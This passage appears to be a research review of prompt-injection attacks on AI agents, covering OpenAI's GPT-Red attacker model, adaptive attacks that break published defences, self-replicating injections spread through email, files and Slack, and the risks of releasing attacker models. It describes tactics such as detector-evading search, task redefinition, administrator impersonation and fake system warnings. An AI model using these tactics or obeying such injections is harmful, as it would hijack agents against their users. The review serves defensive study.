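The competition included GPT-5.1 only in its last wave, so people had less time to study it. They also split their effort across 13 models, while GPT-Red could focus on one.

The requirement to hide the attack could matter even more. It cut the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro by about half and the rate against Claude Opus 4.5 by about three quarters. If GPT-Red didn't have to hide its attacks, much of the gap could come from the difference in scoring. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in another contest, where people had to make the agent complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while the automated attacks needed only the attacker's.

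In the same test, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people did, even though it had only a single attack and couldn't try it out first. This is surprising because the people could test their attacks, and it suggests that the human figure doesn't represent their best work on GPT-5.1. Queries also helped GPT-5.5 considerably, so only part of GPT-Red's lead over people comes from its special training.

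The test also left out part of an attacker's job, because it fixed the scenarios, attack goals and injection points in advance. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try. GPT-Red's strength seems to be refining an attack once it has found one. Dylan Hunn, one of its creators, told MIT Technology Review that it is "extremely persistent about drilling down" into an attack. People might do better on a real product, where they can look for an input that the developer forgot to protect.

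Later rounds could provide a fairer comparison if OpenAI entered GPT-Red under the same rules as everyone else. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Injections that copy themselves

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that make an agent copy them into its own output. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the finding dates from 27 June and that OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulations.

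In the simplest case, an agent has to reply to an email that contains an injected instruction to include the whole original message in the reply. Email programs often do this anyway, so the action looks harmless, but it sends the injection to the recipient. If the recipient's agent reads the reply, it may do the same. Other versions spread through files, code comments and Slack messages, and some made the agent do damage first. One used a fake system warning to get an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. The email and file tests used experimental models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack test used GPT-5.5.

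According to Cross, OpenAI published the finding because the type of attack was new, but people had built something similar before. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* describes a self-replicating prompt, also a laboratory demonstration, that researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit tested on ChatGPT, Gemini and an open model. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* explains that the prompt made a model repeat its input as output so that the prompt could spread to other agents.

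GPT-Red's version may be new in that a trained attacker produced it, but it is unclear how much of the idea originated with GPT-Red. OpenAI has since made self-replication an explicit goal in GPT-Red's training, which suggests it wasn't one before. However, GPT-Red's usual reward depends on achieving the assigned goal, so copying the injection wouldn't increase the reward unless it helped achieve that goal. Cross doesn't report what goal GPT-Red was assigned when it found these attacks.

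OpenAI's examples show one agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents passing it on. Whether it would spread depends on how many agents receive each copy and how often they obey it. If each infected agent reaches ten others and 5% of them copy the injection, each infected agent produces an average of 0.5 new ones, and the injection dies out. With thirty recipients, the average would be 1.5, and the injection would keep spreading until agents or their operators began to block it.

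## Tests with attackers and people the defender did not train against

A defender *overfits* to its training attacker when it learns to resist that attacker much better than it resists others. In CoER, the system built by Zhang and colleagues, training cut the success rate of the system's own attacker by a factor of nearly 200, but cut the success rate of GPT-5.4's attacks on AgentLAB by a factor of less than three. The two attackers had done about equally well against the untrained model, so GPT-5.4's greater strength is unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the tasks also differed.

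A defender can overfit to the wording of attacks, to where injections usually appear, or to what they usually ask for. The value of a held-out test therefore depends on what it changes from training. The table ranks five kinds of test, from weakest to strongest, by how much a developer could learn from a low attack success rate.

| Test | What is new to the defender | What a low rate leaves open |
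|---|---|---|
| New attacks from the training attacker | The exact text | Tactics this attacker never uses |
| The training attacker in new scenarios | The tasks and attack goals too | The same tactics |
| A different attacker with fixed attacks | Some of the tactics | Attacks that someone would write after seeing the defender resist |
| An attacker newly trained against the finished defender | Attacks aimed at its remaining weaknesses | Weaknesses that the attacker failed to find |
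| People paid to succeed | Ideas that no model proposed | Whatever people missed in the time they had |

A high attack success rate on any of these tests shows that the defender is breakable. The order of the tests matters only when rates are low, and it holds only if the attackers are competent. An attacker that trains badly against a strong defender can be a weaker test than a good fixed attacker, as seems to have happened with Shilov and colleagues' attention gates. Attackers that revise their text without updating their weights, like GPT-5.4 on AgentLAB, fall between the third and fourth kinds of test.

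### What happened when attackers adapted to published defences

The first published results for most defences against prompt injection came from the third kind of test. In March 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues made an early attempt at a stronger test in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences: three detectors, four ways of changing the model's input, and fine-tuning on example injections. They attacked two agents, built on the small models Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, in 100 InjecAgent cases.

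Their attack adds a string of tokens to the injected instruction and searches for the string that makes the agent most likely to call the attacker's tool. If a detector guards the agent, the search has to fool both models, so it minimises

$$\alpha\, L_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{detect}}.$$

The first term is small when the agent is likely to obey, and the second is small when the detector is likely to let the text through. One detector flagged 61% of ordinary injections, but 1% of the injections the search produced against the Vicuna agent and 10% of those it produced against the Llama agent.

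Zhan and colleagues searched for attacks against each defence they tested, and the attacks they found succeeded more than 50% of the time against every one. Fine-tuning had looked best on Vicuna, where it cut the success rate of ordinary injections from 56% to 12%, but it had used only injections that the agent already resisted. The search also needed the weights of both the agent and the defence, which an outsider attacking a commercial product doesn't have.

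*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, relied less on such access. It attacked twelve defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, and chose a suitable attack for each.

The search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a few of them, along with the agent's responses, and writes eight new ones. Another model scores the results from 1 to 10, and the program keeps strong attempts of different lengths and styles. The reinforcement-learning attack gives an attacker model the methods section of the defence's paper. The attacker then gets five tries per session, with feedback after each, and learns by GRPO from 32 sessions on each case. For the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

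The table shows the search attack's results for seven of the defences on 80 AgentDojo cases, in per cent. "Fixed" is a standard AgentDojo template, and "search" is the share of cases the attack broke within 800 queries. The last column shows how many of AgentDojo's user tasks the Gemini agent completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed, Gemini |
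|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting (markers around text) | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON (second run to compare tool calls) | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 58 |

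The rise in attack success rate from fixed attacks to search exaggerates the effect of adaptation, because the search gets up to 800 tries and the template gets one. Comparing each defence with no defence is fairer, and it shows that most defences barely helped Gemini. PIGuard helped the most, but it cut the number of tasks the agent completed by about half. Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% with no loss of utility, so the paper's conclusion that Spotlighting and sandwiching add no robustness is too strong for that model.

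Attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which learned from fixed examples, succeeded 5% of the time with the template and 96% with the search. The reinforcement-learning attack always succeeded against StruQ, an earlier defence of the same kind. It also succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, an optimised safety prompt, and on all of them against Circuit Breakers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Circuit Breakers let through fewer prompts than self-play on two of three fixed jailbreak tests, so a good result on such tests is weak evidence that a defence will resist an attacker that learns.

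As a group, people did better than the search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the human advantage therefore came from having hundreds of people try different things.

### Whether any of the twelve had been co-trained

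None of the twelve defences came from training an agent against an attacker that was learning at the same time, so their failure is not evidence that co-training fails. Data Sentinel comes closest. It gives a separate detector model a secret word and instructs it to repeat the word while ignoring the data that follows. If the detector fails to repeat the word, the system treats the data as an injection. Data Sentinel tunes the detector with a minimax objective, like the one in the game theory of co-training, to make it sensitive to attacks that adapt.

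The reinforcement-learning attack still beat Data Sentinel. Its text redefined the user's task instead of overriding it, so the detector still repeated its secret word and did not flag the text. The main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The minimax objective evidently didn't cover attacks that redefine the task.

The training run against Data Sentinel also shows how easily a test can end too soon. At first, all of the attacker's scores were low. Midway through the run, the attacker found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that worked reliably. A researcher who had stopped before then would have reported that the defence was robust.

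*The Attacker Moves Second* offers some indirect support for co-training. In image recognition, training on attacks prepared in advance failed repeatedly, and adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only when it optimised new attacks inside the training loop. The paper adds that this robustness held for the space of attacks used in the optimisation. For images, that space has a simple definition, such as a limit on how much each pixel may change, but nobody has a similar definition for all the misleading emails a stranger might write.

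He and colleagues come closest to directly comparing old defences with one trained on a learned attacker's output. They tested seven published defences on a small Qwen model and, for each, took the highest success rate of any fixed attack and of any adaptive attack. The average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded as much as 50% of the time against some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks, including Meta-SecAlign. Part of this rise comes from running the adaptive attacks only on 40 cases picked for being vulnerable. Their own method, RETA, kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. But RETA also teaches the agent to check each action against the user's request, so this result can't be attributed entirely to training against the learned attacker.

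### A new attacker for every finished defender

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (May 2026) contains a good model for the fourth kind of test, although its defences were not co-trained either. Its main method, ACT, takes a clean prompt $p$ and a copy $p'$ with an injection added. Training changes the model so that its internal state after reading $p'$ matches the original model's state after reading $p$. It minimises

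$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_\theta(p')[\ell,t]-h_{\text{orig}}(p)[\ell,t]\big\rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $\ell$ runs over the network's layers, and $t$ runs over the last tokens that the two prompts share, usually about six. The model has then in effect discarded the injection before it starts to reason. A rival method, BCT, trains the model to write out the reasoning and answer that it would have given to the clean prompt. Both used the same 500 prepared injections.

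The test then runs as follows:

1. The researchers freeze the finished defender.
2. They train a new attacker against it with GRPO, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The attacker practises on 100 examples and makes about 19,200 attempts.
3. They train another attacker in the same way against the undefended model, which checks that the procedure can produce a working attacker.
4. Each attacker writes eight injections for each of 108 new examples. An example counts as broken if any of the eight makes the model begin its answer with a word chosen by the attacker.

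The table compares the results with those of fixed attacks on the same benchmark, AlpacaFarm. The two fixed-attack columns give the percentage of attempts that succeeded, while the other columns give the percentage of examples broken within eight attempts.

| Model | Fixed attacks, ACT | Fixed attacks, BCT | New attacker, undefended | New attacker, ACT | New attacker, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
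| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 100 | 63.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 2.5 | 96.3 | 59.3 | 94.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2 | 17.8 | 90.9 | 49.5 | 42.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3 | 27.6 | 100 | 37.0 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.0 | 3.1 | 100 | 96.3 | 98.1 |

(The paper gives slightly different figures for Phi-4 and Gemma in another place, including 100% for both defences on Gemma.)

With ACT, Qwen3-8B looked almost perfectly secure against fixed attacks, and a small new attacker then broke it on most examples. Extra tries explain little of this. At 0.7% per attempt, eight independent attempts would break only about 5% of examples. The fixed attacks also gave a misleading ranking. On GPT-OSS-20B they favoured BCT, while the new attackers found ACT harder to break. (ACT may owe some of that to poorer work. The model managed at least one clean, correct answer in eight attempts on only 39.8% of examples,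 compared with 68.5% for BCT.)

Testing the attacker on new examples shows whether it has found a general weakness or only memorised what works on particular prompts. Against ACT on Qwen3-8B, its attacks succeeded on 65.0% of the examples it had trained on and 59.3% of the new ones, so most of what it learned was general.

Even this test can underestimate the worst case. On GPT-OSS-20B with ACT, the fixed attacks, a handful of templates, succeeded in 39.3% of single attempts, while the trained attacker broke only 37.0% of examples with eight tries. The templates were therefore at least as dangerous as the trained attacker, although the same procedure had broken the undefended model every time. Developers should report the highest success rate achieved by any available attack.

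### Held-out results for defenders trained with a learned attacker

The next table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for four systems that train a defender on a learned attacker's output. The models, tasks and ways of counting differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Defender | Test | Kind of test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARLAS | Attacker from a separate run | Different trained attacker | 11 | 6 |
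| ARLAS | AgentDojo's attacks | Different, fixed | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| CoER | Its own attacker, new cases | Same attacker | 41.3 | 0.2 |
| CoER | InjecAgent, harder version | Different, fixed | 22.7 | 2.0 |
| CoER | GPT-5.4 on AgentLAB | Different, revises its attacks | 37.4 | 14.1 |
| CoER | Its own attacker, trained further on the finished defender | Newly trained | – | 0.6 at most |
| RETA | Unfamiliar handwritten attacks | Different, fixed | 33.3 | 4.2 |
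| RETA | Six adaptive attacks, average on two models | Different, revise their attacks | – | 2.92 and 3.75 |
| AgentSafeEvo | Its own last attacker, new starting ideas | Same attacker | 92.6 | 49.8 |
| AgentSafeEvo | AgentDojo's attacks | Different, fixed | 22.2 | 6.2 |
| AgentSafeEvo | MCP Security Bench | Different, fixed | 60.4 | 31.3 |

The rate fell in every case that has a figure from before training, so these defenders learned something that works against other attackers. The reduction ranges from less than one percentage point for ARLAS on AgentDojo to tenfold for CoER on InjecAgent. AgentSafeEvo's rows show that an unfamiliar attacker is not always a harder test than a familiar one.

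RETA's average attack success rates are less precise than they look. They match 7 and 9 successes in 240 runs, the number of runs that six attacks on 40 cases each would give. If each attack was tested on 40 cases, a success rate below 10% for a single attack means at most three successes, and the 95% interval for three successes runs from about 3% to 20%.

A newly trained attacker rarely succeeded against CoER, which is encouraging, but its training continued from an attacker that had already trained with CoER, so it may have missed the same weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues also varied how often their attacker could inject text during a task, from once to no limit, and its success rate never exceeded 0.17%. GPT-5.4 succeeded 14.1% of the time as the attacker, which suggests that the type of attacker matters more to this defender than the number of injections. Training still made the agent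 more useful on AgentLAB, where it completed the user's task without obeying the attacker in 77.1% of cases, up from 37.8%.

### GPT-5.6 on withheld attacks, scenarios and human attempts

Wallace and colleagues report resistance of just over 50% to 89% for GPT-5.6 in tests on three things they kept out of its training: the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's stored attacks, one dataset from each broad type of task, and everything to do with agentic coding. GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks, so these are mostly tests of the first two kinds. OpenAI chose the stored attacks because they had succeeded before, and errors in the labels and grading keep any model from a perfect score, so the lower figures don't mean that half of all injections work on GPT-5.6.

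OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.6 in its copy of the 2025 human competition, where the attacker could query the model and revise its text. Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded, the lowest rate of any OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onward. The test left out the protections that surround the model in a real product, so Wallace and colleagues expect real attackers to do worse. When they replayed attacks that people had written for the competition, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. (The grader recorded one success, but a human check found that it was a mistake.)

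The people who wrote these recorded attacks aimed them at 2025 models. Replaying them against GPT-5.6 doesn't test what an attacker could do by reading the model's replies and revising the attack. The ACT experiments show how different the results can be when an attacker can revise.

The GPT-Red paper does not report retraining an attacker against GPT-5.6. Shilov and colleagues trained one against GPT-5.6 Luna, and it succeeded 36% of the time on new InjecAgent goals, about twelve times GPT-Red's success rate per indirect attempt on the same model. InjecAgent's two-tool tasks are easy for an attacker, which may explain much of the difference. Still, the result shows that a published method can find attacks that work on Luna.

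Gray Swan's 15-attempt test is the closest thing to an outside check on OpenAI's larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI helped to run it.

### From one attempt to twenty

OpenAI's later figure for GPT-Red's indirect attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol is 3.77%, or roughly 3.8%. If an attacker makes twenty independent attempts at a scenario, each with that chance of success, the probability that at least one works is

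$$1-(1-0.038)^{20}\approx 0.54.$$

Real attempts are not independent, so the true share of scenarios broken could be much lower or higher. At an average success rate of 3.8%, twenty attempts produce an average of 0.76 successes per scenario. The attacker breaks 76% of scenarios if every success falls in a different one, but only 3.8% if all the successes fall in a few scenarios that break every time.

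Differences in difficulty between scenarios push the share of scenarios broken below 54%, because later successes often come in scenarios that the attacker has already broken. An attacker that learns from its failures raises the share, as does using several different attackers. This may be why repeated attempts broke CoER's finished defender more often than independent attempts would have. Developers can make such estimates unnecessary by publishing the share broken after one, ten and a hundred attempts.

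### What a lower success rate is worth

No test in the ranking can prove that a defender is secure. *The Attacker Moves Second* says that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A developer could reasonably reply that a defence is worth having if it makes attacks harder, even if a skilled attacker can still break it.

The human competition in that paper provides some support. In one scenario, 11.1% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded when it had no defence, compared with 0.4% with MELON. An attacker would need about 250 attempts per success instead of about 9, which gives the provider many more chances to notice the attacker and close their account. But in the same scenario, MELON did not help GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting (1.9% of attempts succeeded without it and 2.4% with it).

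A lower attack success rate helps most against attackers who don't care whom they hit. Suppose a criminal gets the same injection in front of a million agents. At 3.77% he succeeds about 37,700 times, and at 0.21%, OpenAI's figure for Astra, about 2,100 times. That is a large reduction in harm, although 2,100 successes may still make the attack worthwhile. A lower rate protects a single valuable target less well, because someone who wants one company's files can practise on his own copy of the product first and send only an attack that works.

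Training lowers the chance that an attack succeeds but not the damage a successful attack does, so limiting what the agent may do is a way to lower that damage. In one group of defences, which includes CaMeL, the agent plans its actions from the user's request alone, before it reads anything written by a stranger, so an injection cannot add a step to the plan. *The Attacker Moves Second* left these defences out of its tests because the attacks would certainly have failed in most of its scenarios.

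They also warn that planning first suits only some tasks and makes agents noticeably less useful. An agent can't plan ahead if the user asks it to carry out whatever a colleague's email requests, because the steps are in the email. A fixed plan may also leave the details open to manipulation. If the plan is to pay an invoice, a false account number in the invoice could still send the money to the wrong person.

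The software around the agent can enforce a permission rule, which is simpler than training and can work alongside it. For example, the Atlas agent can set an out-of-office reply without permission to write to the chief executive.

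## The risk of building strong attacker models

An attacker model that finds weaknesses for a developer could also find them for a criminal. The danger depends on how much the model adds to what a criminal can already do, and on who can get it. People without a trained attacker broke every agent in the 2025 competition. In OpenAI's copy of that competition, GPT-5.5 did about as well as people did, with no special training in attack. So the fair comparison for a trained attacker is a determined person with a good general-purpose model.

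### The vending machine and the coding agent

Vendy, an agent built by Andon Labs, runs the vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of Vendy, then achieved all three of its goals against the live agent, including cutting prices and cancelling another customer's order. According to OpenAI's blog post on GPT-Red, the simulation closely mirrored the real system, and GPT-Red could send it messages and see the agent's tool calls. OpenAI disclosed the flaws.

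This is good evidence that an attack developed in simulation can work on a real product. It shows little about how much capability GPT-Red adds, because OpenAI reports no attempt by a person or an untrained model on the same machine. GPT-Red succeeded by posing as an administrator, which is an old trick. OpenAI also supplied the simulation. An outsider would have had to build one or practise on the live machine, where somebody might have noticed the failed attempts.

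The coding-agent test does compare GPT-Red with a prompted GPT-5.5, on ten data-theft tasks. The target was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. Wallace and colleagues ran each attacker three times, letting it choose which task to try next and apply lessons from one task to another. The two attackers did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-Red got further on the hard ones and used fewer tokens.

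Training therefore seems to help an attacker little against agents that are easy to break and more against those that are hard to break. But with only ten tasks, the lead can't be more than a few tasks, and a small model is not the best-defended target. A criminal using the public GPT-5.5, however, might run into refusals or lose his account, so GPT-Red could improve on what he has now by more than OpenAI measured.

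### What the developers have released

| Attacker | Starting model | Published or promised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | GPT-5.5 | Description of the method, sample attacks |
| RL-Hammer | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Method and code |
| AutoInject | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Method, code and some learned attack strings |
| PISmith | Qwen, 4 billion | Method and code |
| CoER | Qwen, 9 billion | Method; models and attacks to follow under safeguards |

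OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from the models it deploys. The company says in its blog post that this keeps the malicious skills it trained into the attacker away from adversaries, while still making the production models more robust. Constantin (2026) made a stronger claim in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, writing that the company considers the model too dangerous to let anyone else near it. That claim doesn't appear in the blog post or in Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test*, which also reports the decision.

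OpenAI withholds the attacker model, but the GPT-Red paper describes the training loop and the kinds of task. It also prints eight randomly chosen indirect injections with the models' responses. The injections worked on models ranging from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, but not on GPT-5.6.

The academic groups were more open. Wen and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, published RL-Hammer's code and hope it will lead to stronger and more principled defences. Chen and colleagues published AutoInject's code. In favour of releasing it, they argue that people can't test every combination of model and task by hand, and that tests with fixed templates miss weaknesses. For example, Meta-SecAlign-70B resisted nearly every template but not AutoInject. They also admit that their work "lowers the barrier to attacking deployed agents" and that someone with modest computing power could plausibly extend it to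 live targets.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that PISmith could be misused, but they consider it essential to find and disclose weaknesses before others exploit them. They released the code with documentation of its intended use, which will help honest users but won't prevent misuse. They also say they followed responsible disclosure, meaning that they tested public defences and reported the results to the research community. In software security, the term usually means telling the software's maker first and allowing time for a fix, and they don't mention doing this in the statement.

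Zhang and colleagues are the most cautious of the four. They say CoER's trained models, prompts and collected attacks should be released only with safeguards suited to research that could help attackers as well as defenders. They don't specify in the paper what those safeguards are or who would qualify for access.

### The argument over openness

The best argument for publishing attackers is that a developer's claims about a defence are hard to trust if only the developer can test it. Nobody outside OpenAI can run GPT-Red, so nobody else can check the 0.05% failure rate that the company reports for GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red's direct injections. RL-Hammer, by contrast, has become a common test. Shilov and colleagues used its recipe against their own defence and against GPT-5.6 Luna. Two other groups, Chen and colleagues and Yin and colleagues, compared their attackers with it.

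*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a small example of how this helps. In one InjecAgent case, a user asks an agent to open a recipe page, and the page contains a request to transfer money. An ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and a version trained with the paper's defence both ignored the original request. After 20 passes of RL-Hammer training, the attacker's new text got the ordinary model to make the transfer, but the attacker trained against the defended model still failed. With the original injection alone, the two models would have looked equally safe. (It is a single case, so it illustrates the value of the test better than the strength of the defence.)

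Published attackers also help developers who can't afford to train their own at OpenAI's scale. PISmith's attacker learned from 100 examples. AutoInject takes about an hour and a half on one older graphics card to use all its attempts on a single pairing of task and goal, with most of that time spent waiting for the target's replies. A small company could do this much work before releasing an agent.

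A criminal could also use a strong attacker model, and he needs only one attack that works. The main reason to restrict these models is that some people can't protect themselves in time. When Wallace and colleagues replayed a set of GPT-Red's attacks on models it hadn't trained against, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. An attack that the newest model resists may therefore still work against software that runs on an older one. OpenAI can retrain or withdraw a model it hosts, but the makers of an open-weight model can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Those copies may be vulnerable too, because learned attacks sometimes transfer between model families.

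The strength of the two arguments depends on the attacker. Several good methods for building small attackers are already public, so withholding one more would protect few people and make defences harder to check. Few organisations, however, could build an attacker as strong as GPT-Red, which seems to do better than an untrained model on hard tasks. Keeping its weights private is reasonable on this evidence, though it leaves OpenAI's robustness figures without an independent check.

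### Stolen weights

No source reports the theft of a trained attacker, so this route is conjecture. Someone who stole GPT-Red would get a model trained to write prompt injections, with some training in jailbreaks as well. Because it started as GPT-5.5, it would also have most of the abilities of a recent frontier model. The thief could steer it with examples or train it further against a new target.

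He would still need the hardware to run a model of that size, and a way to try drafts on his target without the provider noticing. OpenAI's newest models might not be his best targets, since fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded in the copy of the human competition. Older models would be easier. How well GPT-Red does against other companies' models is unknown, because the published success rates cover only OpenAI's own. (Wallace and colleagues don't name the model behind Vendy.)

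### Leaked attacks

Stored attacks can be used without an attacker model, and the replay experiment shows that some of them work on models they weren't written for. AutoInject gives a rough measure of how effective a few published strings are. Chen and colleagues found a family of nonsensical suffixes that worked on several models, and they printed the five most common. The table compares the best of these five with the best of AgentDojo's templates, which anyone can copy, across the same 949 pairings of task and goal.

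| Target | Pairings broken by the best printed suffix (%) | Best template (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.4 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.6 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 4.8 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Chen and colleagues cite the 70 pairings broken on Gemini as a sign of danger, but the printed suffixes were less effective than attacks already in circulation. They also say their released suffixes are tied to AgentDojo's tasks and aren't exploits against particular products. That seems fair, although a suffix that works on dozens of pairings isn't specific to any one of them.

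A leak of GPT-Red's attacks would probably be worse, because the stored set is larger and the attacks are stronger. The leaked attacks might also help someone train a new attacker, since imitating successful attacks made CoER's attacker stronger even before reinforcement learning. A developer who learned of a leak could train against the same attacks, but this would take time and wouldn't help people using older models.

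### Replication from published recipes

This route has the most evidence. Researchers regularly rerun one another's attackers, and they can do it even without the code. *The Attacker Moves Second* doesn't include code for its search attack, so Chen and colleagues rebuilt the attack from the description. Their version succeeded in 40.0% of cases on Qwen3-4B and 35.0% on Gemma3-4B, compared with 42.5% and 35.0% for AutoInject. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5-nano as the target, it succeeded in 13.9% of cases, compared with 36.6% for AutoInject.

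The rebuilt attack used a much smaller model and about a third as many queries as the original, because Chen and colleagues wanted to compare it with AutoInject on equal terms. Someone who wanted the strongest attack could use a better model. Withholding the code therefore slowed replication a little but did not prevent it.

GPT-Red would be much harder to copy. The paper explains the training loop, but a copy would also need a frontier model to start from, a range of strong defenders, many realistic tasks and about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. A rival laboratory or a government might have these. A criminal group almost certainly doesn't, though it could train something like RL-Hammer. The evidence comes from researchers repeating experiments, and none of these papers documents a criminal using a trained attacker on a real victim.

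### Attack skill in a deployed model

If one set of weights plays both attacker and defender, as in Self-RedTeam, the finished defender has also been trained to attack. Anyone who downloads it might be able to get it to write attacks by giving it the attacker's instructions. None of the studies measures how much this would help a user who already has other models. A developer could find out by having the model write attacks before and after training and comparing how often they succeed against another agent.

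OpenAI avoids this problem by giving GPT-Red its own weights. GPT-5.6's training included GPT-Red's injections, but rewarded the model for its responses to them, not for writing similar text. GPT-5.6 may have learned something about how such attacks work, but no one has tested whether this made it a better attacker.

### Between release and secrecy

CoER's planned safeguards would amount to staged access, in which researchers get the attacker but the public doesn't. The vending-machine test suggests an alternative, since OpenAI ran GPT-Red itself and told Andon Labs about flaws in the company's product without giving it the model. Other small companies would benefit from the same help, but OpenAI's post doesn't describe such a service.

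Telling developers about an attack before publishing it works best when one company can fix the flaw. OpenAI told the public about Vendy while the new safeguards were still being tested. That matters little for a vending machine in its own office, but it would matter for a bank. OpenAI waited longer with GPT-Red's self-replicating injections, publishing them 90 days after it found them. A general style of attack is harder to handle this way because it may affect many developers, and each may have to retrain a model to resist it.

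Releasing a defender can help attackers even if its attacker is kept private. Meta-SecAlign-70B has open weights and a non-commercial licence, so researchers can study it freely. But attackers can ignore the licence and practise on an open model as often as they like without risking a ban. RL-Hammer trained its attacker against the smaller version of Meta-SecAlign, and that attacker then broke the larger version almost every time.

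A developer can also publish the test without an attacker. AgentDojo, which is free to reuse, supplies the tasks, the attack goals and the code that checks whether an attack worked. Groups with different attackers can then compare results without exchanging attack text. A group without its own attacker would still have to rely on AgentDojo's attack templates, which miss much of what a trained attacker finds.
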